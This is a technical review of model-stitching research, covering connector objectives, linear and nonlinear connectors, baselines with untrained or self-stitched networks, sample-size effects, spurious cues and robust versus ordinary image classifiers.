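Functional latent alignment generally scored higher than direct matching on every architecture, and it did best on the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-16. On the Transformers, connectors trained on the outputs generally gave the highest agreement, but they also made more use of artificial cues that neither network had learned to rely on. Direct matching was the most effective at avoiding such cues on the small Transformer, ViT-Tiny. Part of this comparison used connectors fitted on altered images.

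Athanasiadis and colleagues conclude that no objective is best overall. Higher agreement under one objective could reflect a real correspondence that other objectives miss or one that the objective itself created, and there is no independent measure of similarity to distinguish the two cases.

### Does the score still describe the join?

The join affects later activations only through the receiving part, so matching those activations can miss any difference that the receiving part discards. The class-only connector from the previous section, $T(y)=(1,y)$, is an extreme case. Its source encoded only whether the target's two activations had the same sign, and its $R^2$ at the join was −1, but the stitched network still got every answer right.

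Suppose the later layer in the comparison computes $|b_1+b_2|$ and $|b_1-b_2|$. These values are 2 and 0 for both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The connector reproduces them exactly and does the same for the other two inputs, so later-layer matching is perfect even though the source cannot distinguish $(1,1)$ from $(-1,-1)$. Adding a term for the join with equal weight raises the loss to 0.5, but no other connector has a lower loss, so training can still produce this one.

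With equal weights, the importance of the join also depends on its depth. For ResNet-18, the join term has a weight of 1/9 at the first position, 1/2 at the eighth and 1 at the last. Scores plotted by depth therefore change gradually from measuring mostly later computation to measuring only direct matching. In the first version of the paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues added the later terms one at a time to joins between different layers, and the results shifted smoothly towards the one-way pattern familiar from task-loss training.

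A parallel experiment on a language model separates effects at the insertion point from effects after it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted sparse autoencoders into GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, so inserting one resembles self-stitching with an unusual connector. They trained one version to reproduce the activations at the insertion layer, another to reproduce the model's outputs, and a third to reproduce the outputs and the activations at all later layers, but not at the insertion layer.

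The three versions compared in detail raised next-token loss by similar amounts, between 0.125 and 0.145. But the version trained only on outputs produced activations much further from the original at every later layer, so the frozen model was reaching similar predictions through different activations. Adding the later activations to the objective brought the last layers almost as close to the original as training at the insertion layer did, though a clear difference remained at the insertion layer itself.

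Final-feature matching does not always drift from the target in this way. In Mai and colleagues' experiment, its connectors stayed about as close to the target at the join as those from direct matching. They measured this before any training on the task loss, which could have moved the connectors further away. Reporting the connector's $R^2$ at the join alongside the stitched network's agreement with the target would help interpret high agreement. If $R^2$ is also high, the source can reproduce most of the target's activations, whereas a low $R^2$ means that the source supplies what the receiving part uses, but in a form that may differ greatly from the target's own.

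## Nonlinear connectors and tests of what the connector itself learns

Mai and colleagues joined DINOv2 and SigLIP2 with a small nonlinear connector in most of their experiments. Such a connector can find correspondences that a linear map misses, but it can also do part of the task itself. Distinguishing these two effects requires control experiments with the same connector.

### A perceptron and an adapted Transformer block

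Their main connector is a two-layer perceptron. It turns a token's activation vector $a$, written as a row, into

$$T(a)=\max(0,\,aW_1+c_1)\,W_2+c_2,$$

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. Both networks use vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a perceptron with a hidden layer of the same width has about 2.1 million weights, twice as many as a linear connector.

Another option reuses part of the source network. To make a join at layer $n$, this connector takes the source's activations at layer $n-1$ and runs them through the source's own Transformer block $n$, altered to suit the target. The alteration uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable product to it:

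$$W'=W+UV.$$

$U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. With $r=8$, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix needs 16,384 trained weights instead of about a million. The block contains attention, so this connector, unlike the other two, can move information between tokens.

The table gives accuracy on the satellite images after the two-stage training described earlier.

| Direction | Connector | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
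|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | Linear | 26.1 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| | Perceptron | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| | LoRA | 49.1 | 49.4 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP2 to DINOv2 | Linear | 50.3 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| | Perceptron | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| | LoRA | 48.3 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

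The perceptron does best in nine of the twelve comparisons. It beats the linear connector by 25.6 points at layer 2 from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, but everywhere else the difference is between −2.6 and 3.9 points. With 1,612 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of just over 1 point, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The perceptron scores at layers 6 and 10 from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 also differ from those given earlier, so the figures in this table are safe to compare only with one another.

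The large gap at layer 2 may come from poor training of the linear connector rather than a need for nonlinearity. To check, one could use least squares to fit an affine map from the trained perceptron's inputs to its outputs, then use that map as the connector. If accuracy stayed near 51.7%, the join would not need a nonlinear connector.

Mai and colleagues describe the LoRA connector as the most expressive of the three, yet it scored below the linear connector in ten of the twelve comparisons. They suggest that stitching may benefit from some mismatch, because a connector that reproduced the target's activations exactly could not outperform the target joined to itself. But at layers 18 and 22, the LoRA connector scored 1.6 to 4.9 points below the target joined to itself through a perceptron, so too close a match cannot fully explain the result.

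Another possible explanation is the structure of the block. A Transformer block adds its input to its output through skip connections, so the source's vector passes through in the source's coordinates. Converting it to the target's coordinates would generally take a change of nearly full rank, which low-rank updates are poorly suited to make. The LoRA connector can mix tokens, but it probably cannot reproduce most linear maps. If so, it is not guaranteed to do at least as well as the linear connector.

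### What a linear connector can miss

Suppose a source layer stores the day of the week as a number from 0 to 6, and the target stores it as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Both layers encode the day exactly, yet the best affine map from the number to the circle explains 33% of the variance, and the best affine map from the circle to the number explains 66%. A perceptron with six hidden neurons maps the number to the circle perfectly, because its output can follow a path that changes direction at each day.

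Neural networks store some information in curved forms. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models placed the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's size. The paper adds that no pretrained large language model is known to store a variable nonlinearly and use it in that form.

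A linear connector can match curved representations when both networks use the same shape. For example, if both place the days on a circle in the same order, a rotation can align them. A linear connector has trouble when the two networks store the same content in different shapes. The perceptron's small lead at most joins suggests that such differences matter little between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on this task.

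The perceptron is also so flexible that, with six hidden neurons, it would match the circle just as well if the target placed the days around it in random order. Success therefore shows that the source distinguishes the days, but not that the two networks arrange them in related ways.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

For any pair of networks, if the connector can be any function, some connector reproduces the target exactly whenever the source layer gives every input a different activation vector. This holds however the source stores its information, so the same is true of an untrained network or an encrypted copy of the image.

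A large enough perceptron can do the same on a finite sample. With $N-1$ hidden neurons, it can map $N$ different source vectors to any target vectors. The 14,260 training images in Mai and colleagues' experiment produce about 8.2 million patch vectors, far too many for a perceptron with a thousand hidden neurons to map to arbitrary targets. But task-loss training is much easier because it only has to fit 14,260 labels.

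Sutter and colleagues proved a related result about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The test uses an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should hold one of the algorithm's variables, such as whether two shapes match. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm passes if the network's output always matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. Model Alignment Search, described earlier, makes similar swaps between two networks.

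The theorem states that, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
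- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the unchanged coordinates can still determine the original input, while the replaced ones give the variable's new value. The inverse map can therefore send each combination to an activation vector that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues also show that a Transformer with random weights almost surely keeps its inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

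In one set of experiments, flexible maps succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. The first task was to determine whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both differed, rather than one of each. In a small trained network, orthogonal maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while a ten-layer invertible network used as the map was nearly perfect at every layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map gave the right output in over 80% of swaps.

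They then used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, whereas linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

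These experiments show that a flexible map can score almost perfectly whatever the network has learned, although they did not stitch networks together. The conclusion is limited because the nonlinear map did poorly when the test sentences contained only names absent from the fitting data, so it had not learned a general rule.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with older philosophical arguments that, under loose enough definitions, almost any physical system implements any computation. They still regard an unrestricted map as a valid minimal definition of implementation. In their view, a mapping explains something only if it helps predict behaviour on new inputs, and the right restrictions may differ between systems and tasks. For stitching, this would mean judging a nonlinear connector by how well it works on new inputs instead of ruling it out in advance.

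Requiring linear maps is not a complete safeguard either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a linear alignment map can connect two unrelated directions in a layer. In Pythia-1B, one direction separated sentences with male and female subjects, and another controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no rule linking the two, but with a map that combined them, swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation because it rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map to two coordinates.

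The same kind of map appeared to find the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they contributed little to its addition. An affine stitching connector can make a similar link, as in the earlier example $T(y)=(1,y)$, which connected a direction that separated the classes in the source to one that controlled the answer in the target.

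### Replacing the source with an untrained network

Bansal and colleagues repeated their tests with a randomly initialised source network because a connector might learn to perform the source's computation itself. Random layers still preserve much of the information in the image, and a sufficiently powerful connector could turn that into what the target needs. At later layers the penalty was high, which shows that their 1×1 connectors could not replace the computation that trained source layers perform.

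At early layers, the untrained source had a low penalty, and CKA also rated the early layers of trained and untrained ResNet-18s as similar. A good score at an early join is therefore weak evidence that training gave two networks compatible representations. The gap between trained and untrained sources is more informative. A trained source's penalty of 1 point means little if an untrained source has a penalty of 3 points, but much more if the untrained penalty is 60.

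The baseline applies only to the connector and training procedure used to measure it. A perceptron might succeed with an untrained source where a 1×1 convolution fails, as the flexible alignment maps did on untrained Pythia models. Mai and colleagues' main controls all use trained networks, so they don't show how well the perceptron could do with random features.

Bansal and colleagues' other baseline, retraining the whole receiving part, can succeed even with an untrained source, so it is more useful for interpreting a failed stitch. If retraining succeeds where the connector failed, the source contains the necessary information, but the connector can't convert it into a form that the original receiving part can use. If retraining fails too, the source may have discarded that information.

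### Self-stitching with the same connector

Mai and colleagues were mainly concerned that the connector might improve the network by adapting it to the new task, so they joined each network to itself using the same perceptron, layers and training.

The adaptation effect was large. DINOv2 with only a linear classifier reached 46.7%, while DINOv2 joined to itself at layer 22 reached 69.9%. Using SigLIP2 as the source raised this to 72.2%. So 23.2 points of the 25.5-point gain over the intact target were available without a second network.

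Mai and colleagues report that cross-model stitching beats self-stitching by 0.7 to 5.5 points in classification. The layer-22 results on satellite images, insects and aircraft fit this range when the baseline is the target stitched to itself, except that SigLIP2 to DINOv2 on aircraft scored 0.2 points below the baseline. Against the better of the two self-stitched networks, the differences range from −0.2 to 2.3 points. With this stricter baseline, the cross-model network cannot score higher only because its source has better features than the target.

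The check is less reliable at early joins. On the aircraft images, stitching DINOv2 to itself at layer 6 reached only 37.8%, while stitching SigLIP2 to DINOv2 reached 80.7%. On the satellite images, self-stitching at that layer did worse than leaving the network unchanged, so poor training of the self-stitched baseline may also explain much of the 43-point gap on aircraft.

Mai and colleagues also tested CLIP, trained on images and captions, and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The table shows accuracy on satellite images for joins at layer 22, with self-stitching on the diagonal. A dash marks pairs with no reported result.

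| Source | DINOv2 as target | DINOv3 as target | SigLIP2 as target | CLIP as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| DINOv3 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 72.4 | – |
| SigLIP2 | 72.2 | 69.3 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| CLIP | 64.0 | – | 62.9 | 60.7 |

The source matters much more than the target here. Every network with CLIP as the source scores between 60.7% and 64.0%, and all the others score between 68.9% and 72.4%. This is plausible because the target has only two layers left after the join. CLIP as the target scores 11.2 points higher with DINOv2's layers than with its own. This is evidence that DINOv2 supplies more useful features, not that its representation closely resembles CLIP's.

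### When the stitched network beats its target

Bansal and colleagues take a penalty of zero or below as a sign that the source layers are at least as good for the task as the layers they replace. (Their paper says "non-negative", which must be a slip.) In one experiment, they stitched layers from a ResNet-18 trained for 160 rounds into the same network at 80 rounds, and performance improved. Layers trained on more images also improved the network they were stitched into, as in the earlier example, although CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 at some layers.

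If the connector reproduced the target's activations exactly, the stitched network would have the same accuracy as the target. Any real improvement over the target requires the receiving part to get something different from its usual input, so a score above the target's can't mean that two representations are more similar than identical ones.

The score also depends on the baseline. When SigLIP2 is stitched to DINOv2 at layer 22, relative accuracy is 1.55 against DINOv2 with a linear classifier, but 1.03 against DINOv2 stitched to itself. The self-stitched baseline removes most of the effect of adapting to the task, though the score still measures usefulness more than similarity.

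Agreement with the target's predictions cannot exceed 1, and it can be fairly low even when the stitched network and the target have similar accuracies. Mai and colleagues recorded which of 1,612 satellite images the SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 network and self-stitched DINOv2 classified correctly. The SigLIP2-to-DINOv2 network was right on 163 images that self-stitched DINOv2 got wrong, and wrong on 126 that self-stitched DINOv2 got right. Their predictions therefore agreed on at most 82% of the images, although their accuracies differed by only 2.3 points.

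Mai and colleagues interpret the gains as a fusion of complementary knowledge. When only self-stitched SigLIP2 was right, the stitched network was right 78% of the time, compared with 48% when only self-stitched DINOv2 was right. It therefore drew on both networks, but followed SigLIP2, its source, more closely. It got 47 images right that both self-stitched networks got wrong, and 40 wrong that both got right. That is a net gain of only seven images, so most of the improvement came from images on which the two self-stitched networks disagreed. Repeating the self-stitching from a different random start would show how many of these changes come from retraining the connector alone.

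## How much data the connector sees, and which data

A connector is fitted to a sample of inputs, so the sample's size and content can change the verdict on the same two networks. An affine connector between layers of 512 channels has 262,656 parameters, and an orthogonal one has 130,816 degrees of freedom (512 × 511 / 2). The last blocks of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 have 512 channels on a grid of only 4 by 4 positions. Each position supplies one row of the activation table, so 100 images give 1,600 rows.

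With 16 positions per image, 100 images give 1,600 rows. That is about three rows for each of the 513 unknowns per target channel, compared with more than 1,500 rows per unknown in the earlier example with a 32 by 32 grid. Rows from the same image are also correlated. If all 16 positions within each image held the same vector, the 100 images would give at most 100 different rows, too few to determine the map.

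An orthogonal map has about half as many degrees of freedom as an affine map but needs almost as many rows to determine it. The first row fixes 511 degrees of freedom, the next fixes 510, and so on. Without noise, 511 independent rows therefore determine an orthogonal map, apart from a possible reflection, while an affine map needs 513. The advantage of orthogonal maps is that they fit noise less closely.

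### Fitting a connector to pure noise

Suppose the source and target layers each have 512 neurons that produce nothing but independent random noise. There is no relation to find. With $p$ predictors and $N$ samples, least squares still explains on average

$$\mathbb E[R^2]=\frac{p}{N-1}$$

of the variance in the data used for fitting. For 512 predictors and 1,000 samples, that is about 0.51. The table compares this with the best orthogonal map on the same kind of noise.

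| Connector | $R^2$ on the fitting data | $R^2$ on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.51 | −1.06 |
| Orthogonal with one scale factor | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |

Both maps do worse than a constant guess on new data, because their predictions vary at random and add to the error. A researcher who looked only at the fitting data would conclude that two unrelated layers share half their variance.

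When the layers are related, a small sample enlarges whatever error the best map leaves. For a linear map and independent, normally distributed rows, the expected error on new data is roughly

$$\Big(1+\frac{p}{N-p-1}\Big)\times\text{the error of the best map}.$$

Suppose the best map explains 90% of the variance. With 1,600 independent rows and 512 predictors, a fitted map leaves 1.47 times as much variance unexplained on new data, so $R^2$ falls to about 0.85. If correlation between positions reduced the information in those rows to that of 600 independent rows, the factor would be almost 7 and $R^2$ would be about 0.31.

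The test data should come from images that were not used for fitting, because other positions in the same images resemble the positions used for fitting. For language models, the equivalent is to hold out whole documents. If the researcher also chooses the rank, the sparsity penalty or the learning rate by comparing scores, those scores should come from a separate held-out set.

### How many examples studies use

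Closed-form fits often use very few images. Balogh and Jelasity used 100 for every dataset and evaluated the connectors on test images. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), which joins pretrained networks of different sizes to trade accuracy against speed, also uses 100 by default, but only to initialize its connectors before further training. Athanasiadis and colleagues used 500 for the same purpose. Task-loss training usually uses the whole training set (50,000 images for CIFAR-10).

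A hundred images may be too few for ImageNet, since they can cover at most 100 of its 1,000 classes. Balogh and Jelasity found very low scores between the later layers of a small ImageNet Transformer, and suggest that the network may be too small for the task or that its representations have collapsed onto a few directions. The small sample could also be the cause. Fewer than 1% of the rows come from the class token, the only token the classifier uses.

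Lähner and Moeller's results show how sample size affects different connectors. The table gives the reconstruction error on test images for autoencoders with codes of length 50. An autoencoder using its own codes has an error of 0.476. The perceptron has three layers, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Connector | Free parameters | 100 pairs | 200 pairs | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
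| Rigid map | 1,275 | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Linear map | 2,500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.485 |
| Perceptron | about 60,000 | 0.673 | 0.639 | 0.486 |

The perceptron and the linear map do equally well with the whole training set, but the perceptron is far worse with 100 pairs, even though it fits its training data closely. A study that used only the perceptron and 100 pairs would make the two autoencoders look much less compatible than they are.

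The linear map needs so few pairs because fitting it on fewer pairs enlarges the error of the best linear map, which is small. When fitted on the whole training set, the map adds 0.009 to the autoencoder's own error. If the added error grows in proportion to the error in the code, the formula above predicts an added error of 0.012 for 200 pairs and 0.018 for 100. The measured values are 0.014 and 0.024, which are close to the predictions given the variation between the three repetitions.

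The formula also shows that an unregularised linear fit is worst when the number of pairs is just above the number of dimensions, because the denominator is then close to zero. Maiorca and colleagues worked in this range in the classification experiments described earlier, and left open how many anchors work best.

### When pairs are scarce

With 10 pairs, the data leave about 500 directions of an orthogonal map in a 512-dimensional space undetermined. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares fitting a map directly to the pairs with a spectral method, which summarises each space by a limited number of eigenvectors and then applies an orthogonal map. The spectral method gave higher stitching accuracy on every dataset with 5 or 10 pairs. The direct fit caught up at 50 to 100 pairs on AG News and MNIST, but did not catch up until 500 pairs on CIFAR-100. Changing the fitting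 method may therefore greatly improve a weak score from a few dozen pairs, without adding new ones.

Some spaces can be aligned almost as well without paired examples as with them. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) joined image classifiers of identical design using 1,024 samples, with no information about which activations in the two networks came from the same image. In many cases, its accuracy was close to that of an orthogonal Procrustes map fitted with all 1,024 pairs. The arrangement of the points evidently contained enough information to recover most of the correspondence.

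*From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) represents each input by its similarity to a set of anchors, so that different networks can share the same coordinates. In a test that stitched two vision Transformers on CIFAR-100, results for individual similarity functions changed with the number of anchors and with which anchors were randomly selected. Combining several functions gave the best accuracy throughout. A study with few anchors should therefore repeat the fit with several random selections.

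### Pairing the tokens of language models

Two language models may split the same text into different tokens, so Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, paired each target token with the source token that ended at the same character or, if there was none, the next one to end after it. They fitted affine maps between the models' final hidden states, with a small penalty on the weights, using 4,000 examples that each supplied many tokens. The target's output layer then selected the next token.

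On 100 held-out questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the output layer of Llama 3 8B. Llama scored 58% by itself and 48% through Qwen's output layer. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences may be noise.

Across 34 pairs of models, the quality of the generated text correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched exactly. The way tokens are paired may explain part of this. If the target's token ends after "inter" and the source's ends after "international", the source activation already reflects letters that the target has yet to predict. Such pairs are misleading examples for the connector, and more text of the same kind would not fix the problem.

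### General images and task images

A researcher also has to choose the kind of data. Mai and colleagues tested whether connectors between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 need to be trained on images from the task. They trained one set of connectors on images from each task and another on a general collection of 1.1 million images used to train multimodal assistants. They trained both sets by final-feature matching at layer 22. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe on the stitched network's features, for satellite images (fMoW) and photographs of animal species (iNaturalist).

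| Direction | fMoW, task images | fMoW, general images | iNaturalist, task images | iNaturalist, general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP2 to DINOv2 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 75.5 | 77.7 |

On satellite images, the general connectors are less than 1 point behind, which is within the sampling error for 1,612 test images. On animal photographs, they are level or slightly ahead. Mai and colleagues conclude that the connectors capture a relation between the two networks that isn't specific to a task.

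However, the two sets of training images differed in size as well as kind. There were about 77 times as many general images as satellite images, and the larger sample may have compensated for a worse match to the task. Fitting a third connector on 14,260 general images would separate the two effects. The result also comes from a join with only two layers after it, so there are few layers in which small errors could grow.

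Accuracy on the fitting task may not show how a connector behaves elsewhere. Gorbett and Jana also mapped the outputs of one text encoder to another and applied a classifier trained on the target encoder. They fitted each map on the classifier's training dataset, and accuracy fell by at most 5.8 points. They then used the energy score described earlier to test whether the classifier's confidence could still separate texts in that dataset from texts in another.

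On TREC, a dataset of questions, the AUROC for this test fell by about 0.15 for two pairs of encoders and rose by 0.18 for another. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, no pair changed by more than 0.01. TREC is the smallest of the four datasets in the experiment, so having too little data to determine the map well may explain the larger changes, although the datasets differ in other ways. A map can keep most of the target's accuracy on familiar texts and still change its response to unfamiliar ones.

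### Networks that rely on different cues

If two cues always occur together in the fitting data, a connector can substitute one for the other. Smith and colleagues tested this with coloured versions of MNIST. One network learned to name digits on backgrounds of random colour, and another learned to name the background colour behind random digits. They fitted and tested the connector on images where each digit had its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1.

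When the colour network was the source and the digit network the target, the stitched network did better than the intact digit network at every join. The connector could map the activations for red to the region that the receiving part classifies as 0. The data did not penalise this, because red and 0 always appeared together.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a source network on plain coloured images and joined it to a network that classified greyscale digits with 99.0% accuracy. When they fitted and tested the connector on plain colours, accuracy was 100% at every join. This experiment departs from normal stitching because the fitting data did not come from the target network's task, but it rules out leaked shape information as an explanation.

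The same can happen with photographs. Smith and colleagues stitched a standard ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, to one trained on altered images whose texture no longer predicted the class. The second network alone was 60.18% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. The stitched network was more accurate than that at the last four of six joins, reaching up to 74.34%. Stitching in the reverse direction gave at most 49.17%, compared with 76.13% for the intact ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues attribute this lower accuracy to the source network's weaker performance on its own task.

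They also joined an ImageNet network to one that identifies birds from spectrograms of their songs, and matched ten classes of photographs to the ten bird classes. The joined network's accuracy exceeded the bird network's 77.98% only at the last join, where it reached 88.40%. Only a linear classifier remains after that join, so the high accuracy reflects how well the ImageNet network separates the photographs rather than what the bird network learned.

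How the data is paired determines which images a stitched network generates. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder for pictures of clothes to a decoder for digits, and trained the connector to map each type of clothing to an assigned digit. The output looked like digits, although the encoder had never learned to represent them.

High accuracy also can't show which network has the better representation. The colour network improved on the digit network when it supplied the early layers, but the digit network also improved on the colour network at some joins when they swapped roles. Ranking them by these improvements would therefore make each network better than the other.

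### Fitting on inputs the source cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues respond by changing the fitting data. They require that when the source represents two inputs identically, the stitched network should treat both much as the intact target does. A source that encodes only colour fails this requirement when the target responds to shape, because the source represents two red images with different digits identically, while the target distinguishes them.

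Most datasets do not contain such pairs, so they generate them for each join:

1. Take a training image $x$ and record the source activations $f_{\le i}(x)$.
2. Start a new image $x'$ from random noise and adjust its pixels for 200 steps to reduce the relative distance $\|f_{\le i}(x')-f_{\le i}(x)\|/\|f_{\le i}(x)\|$.
3. Replace every training image in this way.
4. Fit the connector on the new images, using the target's own activations or outputs for $x'$ as the goal.
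5. Measure agreement with the target on ordinary test images.

For 50,000 images, the second step takes 10 million updates, while ordinary task-loss training takes 1.5 million passes. Each join also needs a new set of images.

Suppose colour and shape are each coded as 1 or −1, and always match in the original images. The source outputs the colour and the target outputs the shape. An ordinary fit finds the connector $T(c)=c$, which is right on every image. The artificial images keep the colour, but nothing fixes their shape. With squared error, the best connector outputs the average target activation among the inputs that share a source activation $a$:

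$$T(a)=\mathbb E\big[g_{\le j}(x')\mid f_{\le i}(x')=a\big].$$

If the artificial images of each colour are split evenly between the two shapes, this average is zero and the connector passes on nothing. The connector could still work if the source encoded both colour and shape, because the artificial images would then preserve both.

The test therefore detects when the source discards information that the target uses, but not when the source keeps information that the target doesn't use. A source that encodes both colour and shape can pass even if the target uses only shape.

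Fitting to true labels cannot benefit from the artificial images, because the source activations and labels stay nearly the same and the target's early layers never process $x'$. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore use it to check the images. If true-label fitting works as well on them as on the originals, they have kept the information that the source uses. Performance on the two sets was close on CIFAR-10, but on a 100-class version of ImageNet there was a noticeable gap from the early or middle layers onwards. They argue that this gap cannot explain their main results, because it does not follow the same pattern with depth.

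### Pixel shortcuts and cues that neither network has seen

To test the method, a pixel whose colour indicated the class was added to each CIFAR-10 image. A network trained on these images relied on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. A connector joined this network to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that did not use the pixel, and was fitted on images that contained both the pixel and the pictured object.

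With ordinary fitting, every objective tested gave high agreement at deep joins. When the connector was instead fitted to the target's activations or outputs on the artificial images, agreement fell quickly to chance. The four sources described earlier ranged from the target itself to this pixel-trained network. Fitting on the artificial images lowered agreement more sharply as the source's training became less like the target's, but ordinary fitting did not show this progression.

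Repeating the comparison on VGG-16 and two vision Transformers gave broadly similar results. Direct matching on ordinary images was a partial exception. It often gave low agreement for the pixel-trained source until the deepest joins, so it detected some of the difference without artificial images.

A harder case is a cue that neither network has learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a source network trained on ten ImageNet classes to a target network trained on CIFAR-10. They added class-dependent pixels to the images when fitting the connector, but not when training either network. To measure reliance on the pixels, they tested the stitched network once with the usual pixels and once with the pixels reassigned to the wrong classes. If agreement with the target were 80% in the first test and 50% in the second, the connector's reliance on the pixels would be 30 percentage points.

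With ordinary fitting, connectors trained on every objective relied on the pixels, most of all when each class had its pixel in a fixed place. Fitting on the artificial images greatly reduced this reliance, often almost to zero, except when the objective used true labels. The pixels predict the class in the altered photographs, but they don't necessarily predict how the target responds to an artificial image.

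These experiments support the method because the researchers knew which cues the networks had learned. For most pairs of networks, nobody knows this. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of similarity to check against, so they judge the method by whether it gives sensible results in cases like these. They tested only image classifiers.

### Robust and ordinary networks

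An adversarial image has small changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. Robust networks train on both adversarial and clean images. In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity used true-label fitting and found that robust and non-robust networks were functionally similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks of each kind. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial changes could alter each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

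They fitted and tested connectors separately on clean and adversarial images, so that good performance on one kind could not hide failure on the other. With ordinary fitting, all pairings appeared compatible on both kinds of image under both direct matching and functional latent alignment. Training the connector on the target's outputs failed when the target was non-robust and the fitting images were adversarial.

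When the connector was fitted on images that produced the same response in the source network as the originals, robust and non-robust networks now differed even on clean images, and pairs of robust networks agreed most. Robust networks also agreed more with each other in tests on VGG-16 and a small Transformer.

The other pairs may agree less because the networks use different features of real photographs, or because they respond differently to artificial images unlike anything in their training data. Earlier work that Athanasiadis and colleagues cite found that non-robust networks ignore differences between images in idiosyncratic ways, and that adversarial training reduces this. Two ordinary networks could therefore score poorly on this test even if they rely on much the same features in the photographs they normally classify. Generating the artificial images from other photographs instead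 of random noise would help show how much of the drop in agreement comes from their unfamiliar appearance.
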